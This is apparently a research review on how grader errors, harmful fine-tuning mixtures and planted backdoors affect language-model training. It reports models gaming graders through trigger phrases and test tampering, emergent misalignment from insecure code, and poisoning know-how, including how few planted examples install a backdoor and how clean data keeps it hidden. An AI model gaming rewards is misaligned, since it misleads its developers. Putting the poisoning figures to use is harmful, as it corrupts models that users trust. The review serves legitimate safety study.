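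Take a question that the model gets right half the time and a grader that passes 80% of correct answers:

| Wrong answers passed | J | Speed relative to a perfect grader | Bad answers in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0% |
| 78% | 0.02 | 1/40 | 0% |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | no systematic change |
| 82% | −0.02 | 1/40, in reverse | 100% |

Between 78% and 82%, the speed passes smoothly through zero, while the long-run outcome jumps from all good answers to all bad ones. This is a phase transition in the strict sense, but it appears only after very long training. A developer who stopped after an ordinary number of steps would find nearly the same model on either side.

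Many developers penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, which removes the jump. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles where the rewards and the penalty balance, and that this point moves smoothly as J changes sign. With a penalty strength β of one tenth of η, the question in the example would end with 47% bad answers under the 78% grader and 53% under the 82% grader. But when J is positive, the penalty also means that a noisier grader leads to a worse final model as well as slower training.

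### Coding experiments around J = 0

Rad and colleagues tested the law without such a penalty by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded each program with unit tests and then changed verdicts at random to produce a chosen J. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

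| J | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the law in every row. Lowering J from 1 to 0 reduced performance by 7.4 points in total, and lowering it by another 0.1 reduced performance by a further 13.2 points.

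That last drop is much steeper than the law predicts. For a question with a starting accuracy of 13%, the formula predicts that accuracy at J = −0.1 will initially fall at between an eighth and a third of the speed at which it rises at J = 0.3. In the experiment, the model lost nearly all of its ability at J = −0.1 and gained two or three points at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A deteriorating model may write longer answers, and answers over the length limit automatically score zero. This adds false negatives and lowers J further, so the real J may have been well below −0.1 by the end.

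The two rows at J = 0.3 differ because the law also contains σ(p), the standard deviation of the rewards. When a model is usually wrong, a grader that passes few answers makes this standard deviation small, and dividing by it enlarges the advantages. At 13% accuracy, learning should start more than twice as fast with the grader that only makes false negatives. Late in training, that grader should become the slower one. Under the law, the share of bad answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the grader makes no false negatives, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t if it does.

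The experiment did not test whether graders with a positive J all lead to the same final accuracy. Training ended after two passes through the data, when the models trained with noisier graders were still less accurate.

### Random errors in other experiments

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives a more detailed curve. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python tasks and, with a set probability, reversed all the test results for a group at once. At every noise level up to 20%, the final score was within one point of the clean result, which was 89.0 out of 100. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% noise, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower from 40% upwards. As with flipped preferences, the damage accelerates towards 50%, where J reaches zero. Because there were only three to six runs per noise level and 90 test problems,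 the true losses at low noise could be a few points larger.

J does not fully determine the damage, even when the errors are random. At 10% noise, J is 0.8 whether the grades are reversed for whole groups of answers or for each answer independently. The best score was 0.891 with group reversals and 0.864 with independent ones, compared with 0.900 without noise. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size, so the average update keeps the right direction at 80% of its strength. Independent reversals scramble the order of answers within a group.

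Real graders fall between these two extremes. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) graded 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. With that correlation, eight verdicts carry about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may reflect differences in how hard the questions are. Some correlated errors are fairly harmless, because a group produces no update if the grader rejects all eight answers when all are correct.

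Tolerance of random errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. It learned nothing when 50% of verdicts were reversed, as the law predicts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the law predicts only slower learning. In another experiment in the survey, El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Large losses are compatible with the law here because the penalty makes the final accuracy depend on J.

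### Errors tied to particular questions

A weak set of unit tests passes the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out over training as random reversals do. Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same.

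On 292 unseen tasks, the models trained with the larger test set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the weak tests. The upper 95% confidence limit was 0.75, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points with no matching change in ability. About 15% of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the larger set, and this share did not grow significantly during training. Runs twice as long (800 steps) with two other small models showed no growth either, although for one of them a four-point rise would have had a 63% chance of going undetected.

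The errors were concentrated on the 77 tasks that a check before training had flagged as leaky. On these, 45.9% of passing programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. Some of the failing programs were correct and failed because the larger set had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases and judged 48% to be real bugs, with a 95% interval of 36–61%. In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the larger set, so the whole positive update went to suspect code.

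The untrained model already produced most of these bugs, so training seems to have selected them rather than created them. Since J was positive on average, the law correctly predicts that they would not become more common. It also predicts that they would eventually disappear, but their share fell in only one of the three model families. The tests gave a program with a missed bug the same reward as a correct program, so the reward favored neither.

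One weak point of the law is its assumption that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to pass. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 15% contain a bug that the tests always miss and 35% contain a bug that they always catch. All correct answers pass, as do 30% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.7 and the law predicts that wrong answers will disappear. But if training raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, it removes only the bugs that the tests catch. The model ends up with 77% correct answers and 23% wrong ones. Every remaining wrong answer passes, so J is 0.

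Rad and colleagues extend their law to many kinds of right and wrong answers, but give every wrong kind the same pass rate. In the extended version, the correct solution that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. By the same mathematics, a bug that always passes could crowd out the correct solutions on a task if it started out more common than any of them. Zhang saw no sign of this. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different.

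Wrong answer keys did more damage than weak tests. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model after replacing correct keys with wrong answers the model had produced. The loss of accuracy rose steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. The lack of a threshold makes sense if the law applies to each question separately. A wrong key makes J negative for its own question without affecting the others, so more contamination increases the number of questions with a negative J rather than lowering J on every question.

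The law predicts the size of the damage less accurately. When every key was wrong, J was negative, so the model should have got worse. Instead, it did better on its first attempts than before training, about as well as when the grader rewarded only the correct answer format. When the keys were random numbers, accuracy fell 6.7–27.8% below the untrained model's, although such keys rarely match any answer and the law would predict almost no change.

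Zhu and Kang dispute earlier reports that models learn well from completely wrong answer keys. In the dataset behind one such report, they found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They also tested the effect of ordinary human error, using a dataset for translating questions into database queries in which 372 of 600 examples needed correction. Training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5–12% across five models.

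The result also depends on what the model can do before training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the researchers replaced answer keys with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all the keys were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but generalised poorly. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes this kind of tolerance to how well a model's existing abilities fit the task.

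Random rewards, for which J is 0, are the most extreme example. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The cause is still disputed, but one possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the literature may overstate how much grader error is tolerable.

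### When the policy finds the grader's mistakes

The law also assumes that the error rates do not depend on what the model learns. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested graders for which this is false. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built one kind of error into the grader at a time. Before training, the models solved 21% and 16% of the test problems. After 500 steps they solved these percentages:

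| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes every answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes every answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors with a J of 0.5 did limited damage, but errors that the model could trigger led to a plateau or a collapse. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Almost every answer passed, so the grades no longer encouraged improvement. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write a piece of code followed by an arbitrary number, and it lost the ability to do the sums.

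The initial J did not predict whether training would succeed. A grader can begin with very few false positives and still cause a collapse if the model learns to produce the wrong answers it accepts. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, the initial J was near 0, but the Qwen model switched to Chinese and still learned, with a delay. Fewer errors can also do more harm. A grader that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value led to worse results than one that accepted them on both sides, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

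The outcome depended largely on how often the untrained model produced the trigger and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Answers containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were worse than average, to about the same degree. The untrained model used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its answers, and rewarding that phrase reduced final accuracy to 2%. It used "let me verify" in 5.9%, and accuracy still reached 89% when that phrase was rewarded. A rare trigger that appears in worse answers fades before training can amplify it. As with planted preferences, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does.

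Egashira and colleagues also varied how often the grader passed answers for containing "python". When it always did, accuracy collapsed. At 80%, learning was much slower, and the Qwen model began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, training was almost normal. This is likely because training favors whichever passes more often, the trigger or honest answers. A trigger that works 80% of the time passes more often than honest answers when the model is right 20% of the time, but less often once the model is right more than 80% of the time. If the trigger always works, honest answers can't pass more often at any accuracy. Three levels are too few to locate a threshold, but this explanation would put it near the highest accuracy the model can reach with honest answers.

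Models also learn to exploit grader mistakes that nobody planted. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter language model as the judge in one run, the judge's rewards rose while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score ended at 0.869. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of the trained model's outputs were reduced to the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In Li and colleagues' experiment on mathematics problems, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

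A judge's error rates can also shift without any such trick, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without an answer key that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If that judge passed 80% of correct answers from both, its J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03. Training could then cross the boundary because the model had improved, even if the grader and its data stayed the same. This is a hypothesis, since the measurements compared different models and did not follow one through training.

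A small amount of bad data from an earlier stage of training can lead a model to cheat during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues, also in the survey, fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which tampered with the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance levelled off instead of collapsing.

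Occasional use of a perfect grader helps, but how much depends on the type of failure. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, models that would have plateaued came close to normal accuracy. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect grader on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader then passed everything, so the models learned only from the steps that used the perfect grader.

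## Fine-tuning on a mixture of good and harmful answers

Supervised fine-tuning on harmful example answers can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original finding from 2025. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not show it.

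Newer models are also susceptible. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had a judge score answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Training on insecure code lowered the average from 93 to 42 for GPT-4.1 and from 89 to 54 for Qwen3.5-397B. The same models scored 94 and 84 after training on secure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens a malicious character because that makes those answers more probable, and the model then misbehaves on other subjects too.

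### How the score is made

In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times each. A second model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original experiment found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the alignment cut-off between 50 and 90, which changed the rates but not the pattern before and after fine-tuning. Low rates should also be compared with a baseline,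 since fine-tuning on two datasets without malicious content still produced 4.5% and 5.9% misaligned answers in *Position* (2026).

Counting the answers that score below a cut-off can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a model's alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the average falls steadily from 90 with no bad data to 30 with only bad data. At 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% bad data, the share of answers scoring below 30 would be almost 0%, 0.1%, 2%, 16% and 50%. If the average fell steadily because more and more answers switched from harmless to very harmful, that share would rise in a straight line. Real scores are less smoothly distributed than a bell curve. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different values, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular number.

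### The GPT-4o mixtures

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share with incorrect answers. One series mixed secure with insecure code. The other mixed correct health advice with subtly wrong advice, such as taking aspirin, a blood thinner, to prevent nosebleeds. A stricter judge rated the models' answers to 44 questions from 1 to 5 for malice, and answers scoring 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

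Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were incorrect, whereas for code it appeared at 75% and was mild. At 5%, the misalignment score was still zero in both series, although the activation of an internal feature linked to toxic characters had already risen. The test may explain part of the difference between health and code. Ten of its 44 questions concern health, so a model trained on bad health advice does not have to generalise far to fail them. Models trained on code also sometimes answer with code, which does not count as misaligned.

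These results locate the onset only roughly. It lies between 5% and 25% harmful answers for health, and between 75% and the next lower share tested for code. The rate could jump or climb smoothly between the tested shares. For example, a rate that grows smoothly with the fourth power of the harmful share and reaches 40% when all the answers are harmful would be 0.0003% at a 5% share, 0.16% at 25% and 13% at 75%. On a test that cannot detect very low rates, this smooth increase would also seem to start suddenly.

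Judging by the zeros, the curve does seem to start out nearly flat. In a related test by Wang and colleagues, one answer amounted to 0.1% of the total, which implies about 1,000 answers per model. If the mixtures were tested on as many answers, and damage were proportional to the share of harmful data, a dataset that misaligned 20% of answers undiluted would misalign about ten in a thousand when it made up 5% of the mixture. As the share of insecure code rose, the models began to write vulnerable code slightly before their other behaviour worsened. Wang and colleagues caution that 25% is not a lower limit, since other poisoning attacks have worked with much smaller shares.

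### More doses and more runs

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at five levels of contamination, with three runs each. The first column of results shows how often models trained on faulty code gave poor or dangerous answers to coding questions. The other two show misaligned answers to general questions after training on faulty financial advice:

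| Incorrect share | Bad coding answers | Misaligned, obvious finance errors | Misaligned, subtle finance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 49% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

Coding ability declined at an accelerating rate. Incorrect financial advice caused no broad misalignment until it made up at least half the data, and faulty code caused none at any level. These figures do not match the paper's conclusion that 10–25% incorrect data sharply reduces safety. The onset of misalignment may also have been more gradual than the results suggest, because Ouyang and colleagues recorded only each model's most probable answer. Harmful answers could have become fairly likely without appearing in the results, as in Rando and Tramèr's backdoor experiment.

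Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three times on most mixtures and six times at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every share up to 90%. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure training examples:

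| Model | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The same models therefore produce two very different dose-response curves. The curve is nearly flat up to a dose of 90% without the coding instruction, but most of the rise occurs before 20% with it. A dose can appear safe on the standard test because the model misbehaves only in contexts that resemble the bad data.

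The difference in clean data may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment at 75% insecure code while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none at 90%. A model can easily distinguish chat from code and confine its bad behaviour to code, but it has no such clear distinction to use when similar requests get both secure and insecure answers. But Ouyang and colleagues also used correct code as the clean data and found no broad misalignment, so this difference cannot be the whole explanation.

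Averages can hide thresholds as well. With the coding instruction, Dubiński and colleagues found that the average rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate for some questions jumped beyond a certain share. For others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The confidence intervals at the peaks and troughs did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If eight questions each jump at a different share, their average rises in small steps that are easy to mistake for a gradual increase.

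*Homeopathic Learning* tested the most finely spaced series of mixtures. It trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, using 17 different shares of answers that cheat on a task and repeating each run three times. When the model was tested without any special instruction, the average misalignment rate was 3–5% at every share, including zero, which is close to the baseline for harmless data in *Position*. But every cheating example came with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script, so the model could learn to misbehave only when it saw something similar. When such a cue was present, adding clean data could strengthen the misalignment.

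### Realignment and the length of answers

Wang and colleagues also took a GPT-4o model that they had misaligned with 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure code. After 35 updates on about 120 examples, the misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of updates. On a broader set of questions, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 updates.

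The share of bad data therefore does not predict the outcome on its own. About 98% of the examples in the two rounds of training were insecure code, and the model passed the test, but a model trained on a shuffled mixture with 75% insecure code failed it. The most recent examples counted for more. The repair was also harder than the contrast between 6,000 examples and 120 suggests. At the paper's usual batch size of 64, the first round took about 94 updates, fewer than three times as many as the second.

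Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that fast realignment can be largely an artefact of answer length. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the near-instant realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

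Response length could mimic a threshold in at least two ways. One is arithmetic. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to predict the tokens (words or word fragments) of the answers, as *TAME* (2026) emphasises, so longer answers can contribute more to each update. If good answers are L times as long as bad ones and every token has equal weight, the share of bad tokens is

ε/(ε + L(1 − ε)),

where ε is the share of bad examples. When good answers are three times as long, bad examples making up 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the data contribute only 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the tokens. Damage proportional to the bad tokens would then look flat at low doses and steep at high ones, with a slope nine times as great at the end as at the start. The effect disappears if the training software gives every answer equal weight whatever its length.

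The other possibility is that the model changes its style first. It can learn to write longer answers from a few examples, and if it associates long answers with careful advice, its misalignment score may fall abruptly before it has unlearned the harmful behaviour. Rao and colleagues did not establish which mechanism was responsible. They also studied only one model and mainly one subject, so their result casts doubt on the GPT-4o realignment without refuting it. An experiment that mixes good and bad answers must match their lengths before a jump in the score can count as evidence of a threshold.

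### Sudden changes during training

All the dose-response curves above compare finished models. In 2025, Turner and colleagues instead studied how a model changed during training on a single harmful dataset. They used a rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original model frozen and learns a small correction that can push the activations in only one direction. That direction is easy to follow from one update to the next. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner's team found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime.

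Rao and colleagues looked for the same transition by comparing the adapter's position five updates before and five updates after each point in training. This comparison gives −1 for a straight path and +1 for a complete reversal. The value spiked around update 200 in the first round of risky advice, but not in later rounds, and the spike did not coincide with a rise in misalignment. They failed to reproduce the signal in one model, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the misalignment rates they cite for comparison come from a larger adapter.

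Behaviour can still change quickly during training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on insecure code and tested them every few updates. Only two became misaligned in both runs. One of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, stayed aligned until update 8 of 40, when it had learned 93% of the coding task, and then its alignment deteriorated sharply. When trained on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Health data thus caused misalignment earlier in training, and it also did so at lower doses in the GPT-4o mixtures.

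Whether the change looks sudden depends partly on what misalignment is plotted against. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) plots it against training loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts its training answers. In most cases, misalignment rose smoothly as the loss fell. Because the loss sometimes drops within a few updates, the same change could look abrupt if plotted against training time.

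Too little training can also make it falsely appear that harmful data has little effect below a certain amount. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad career advice, with twelve runs per setting. Five per cent of the dataset, about 295 examples, misaligned the model as much as all 5,900 did, while 1% had little effect. But in batches of 16, 1% of the data provides only about four updates, so training ended before the learning rate reached its full value, which takes ten. When they repeated the most influential 1% until training had as many updates as with the full dataset, those 59 examples produced most of the full effect. The least influential 1% still had very little effect.

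The choice of examples mattered at higher doses too. One selection of 5% of the bad advice led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, and another to only 20%. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more misalignment than the sum of the separate effects.

Paulo and colleagues added no correct answers, so even their dataset of only 295 examples was 100% bad. In the GPT-4o health series, about 300 bad examples among 5,700 correct ones caused no measurable misalignment. The models and subjects differ, but the contrast suggests that correct answers counteract bad ones on the standard questions, and that neither the number of bad examples nor their share is enough to measure the dose.

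## Hidden triggers and the number of bad examples

Correct labels can outweigh a mislabelled comparison, but clean documents do little to counteract a backdoor. They almost never contain the trigger phrase an attacker has invented, so adding more of them doesn't teach the model how to continue after it. The number of poisoned examples should therefore matter more than their share of the data. Experiments mostly support this, but the number needed ranges from about twenty to more than 50,000, and some clean data makes a backdoor stronger.

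### A fixed number of planted documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch and found that 250 planted documents work at every model size, while 100 are too few. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes, of 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each dataset and ran every combination with three random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of its data.

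They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. If the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50, the text had visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 in every configuration by the end of training.

Model size and dataset size grew together except in the runs with half and double the data. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. But 250 documents also worked when a model of the same size received up to four times as much clean text, so dilution seems to have little effect, at least over that range.

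The threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250 planted documents, but the experiment tested no numbers in between, so the sharpness of the threshold is unknown. In every run, the backdoor emerged after the model had seen a similar number of planted documents, most consistently in the runs with 500. For this kind of contamination, a half-trained model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a fully trained model that received half as many planted documents.

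Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that used less compute. These tested a backdoor that switches the output from English to German in Pythia, an open model of 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on the share. They also started from three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, where a batch is the set of examples used for one update of the model. About four fully poisoned batches were enough to install the backdoor from each starting point.

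Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poison. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and fine-tuning Pythia to answer German questions in English almost removed it. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining, but they did not show that it would survive in a finished chatbot.

### Examples and updates

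The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula,

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ),

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data adds only about three examples to the attacker's task.

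The formula also predicts how the success rate rises with the number of poisoned examples. In a dataset of 10,000, the predicted rate is 1% with 5 poisoned examples, 11% with 10, 55% with 20 and 78% with 30. The rise is steep enough to call a threshold, but it is smooth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the details of the curve are not very reliable.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. A German-language backdoor added to GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model. At the smallest dataset size, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

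The number of poisoned examples may be a proxy for the number of updates a model makes on poisoned data. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch. When the share was larger, the attack required more poisoned examples in total. A model updates once per batch, so 500 poisoned examples in one batch produce one update, while the same 500 spread over five batches produce five. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential updates on poisoned data to learn a backdoor.

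Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a hidden trigger's success depends on how many training updates include bad examples, though they did not test this directly. This would explain why the number of examples works so well as a measure when an attacker's documents are scattered thinly, since nearly every document falls in a different batch and contributes to its own update. It would also fit the effect of the learning rate, since larger updates mean fewer are needed. The hypothesis also fits Paulo and colleagues' results with bad career advice, where 59 examples did little until repetition gave them more updates.

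### Behaviours that take more poison

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can have. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more complex one, in which a model working as an agent misbehaves after a trigger. The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of text. With 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor worked on only 0.8% of prompts after all later training stages, even with 32 attempts at each. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data, it worked on 20%.

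Fifty thousand documents is 200 times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish, so the number required is not the same for every behaviour. The experiment does not show whether the harder behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the dataset, because the dataset had a fixed size and both rose together. Each amount was also tested in only one run. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that 50 poisoned examples were enough to bring a backdoor in an adapter to its maximum effect. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% for every number of poisoned examples tested.

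*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough sweep for an agent. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to take a hidden harmful action when a trigger was present. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model took the harmful action on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and was commonly installed from about 1,000.

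The boundary is wide, and outcomes within it depend on chance. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical. In this region, the amount of poisoned data determines the probability of a working backdoor but is a poor predictor of any single run's result. Four seeds are too few to measure that probability, since two successes out of four are compatible with a probability anywhere from 7% to 93%.

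Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. Grouped by share, their runs came out like this:

| Poisoned share | Runs with an installed backdoor | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

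The dip at 35–45%, cited as evidence against the poisoned share as the explanation, could easily be chance, and the rate rises strongly overall. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so runs with a large poisoned share usually also had many poisoned examples, and the effects of the two cannot be separated using the table.

The runs with just under 750 poisoned examples provide better evidence. They failed even when those examples made up nearly half the data, while two runs with a poisoned share of 15–25% succeeded. However, every run made two passes through its data, so runs with little clean data also had fewer updates. If success depends on the number of sequential updates, some of the failures may reflect too little training.

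Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely. With 795 clean examples, the typical installed backdoor fired on 94% of requests without the trigger, which any user would notice. With 3,181, it fired on 0.3%. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the action, and enough clean ones for it to learn when not to take it.

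### Clean data that creates a backdoor

In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the 5,000 poisoned lists had no visible effect until the researchers added clean ones. Adding lists also meant more training, so to test whether that explained the effect, they trained a model on the poisoned lists alone for as many updates as the largest mixture had. It still never answered in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The effect disappeared completely when the researchers deleted the names from every list, or when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers. For the effect to appear, the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data in everything except the trigger and the trait.

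The effect is not confined to lists of numbers or to language models:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| German answers, Gemma-3-4b | 0% | 98.7% |
| Nineteenth-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Digits misread as 7, small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |

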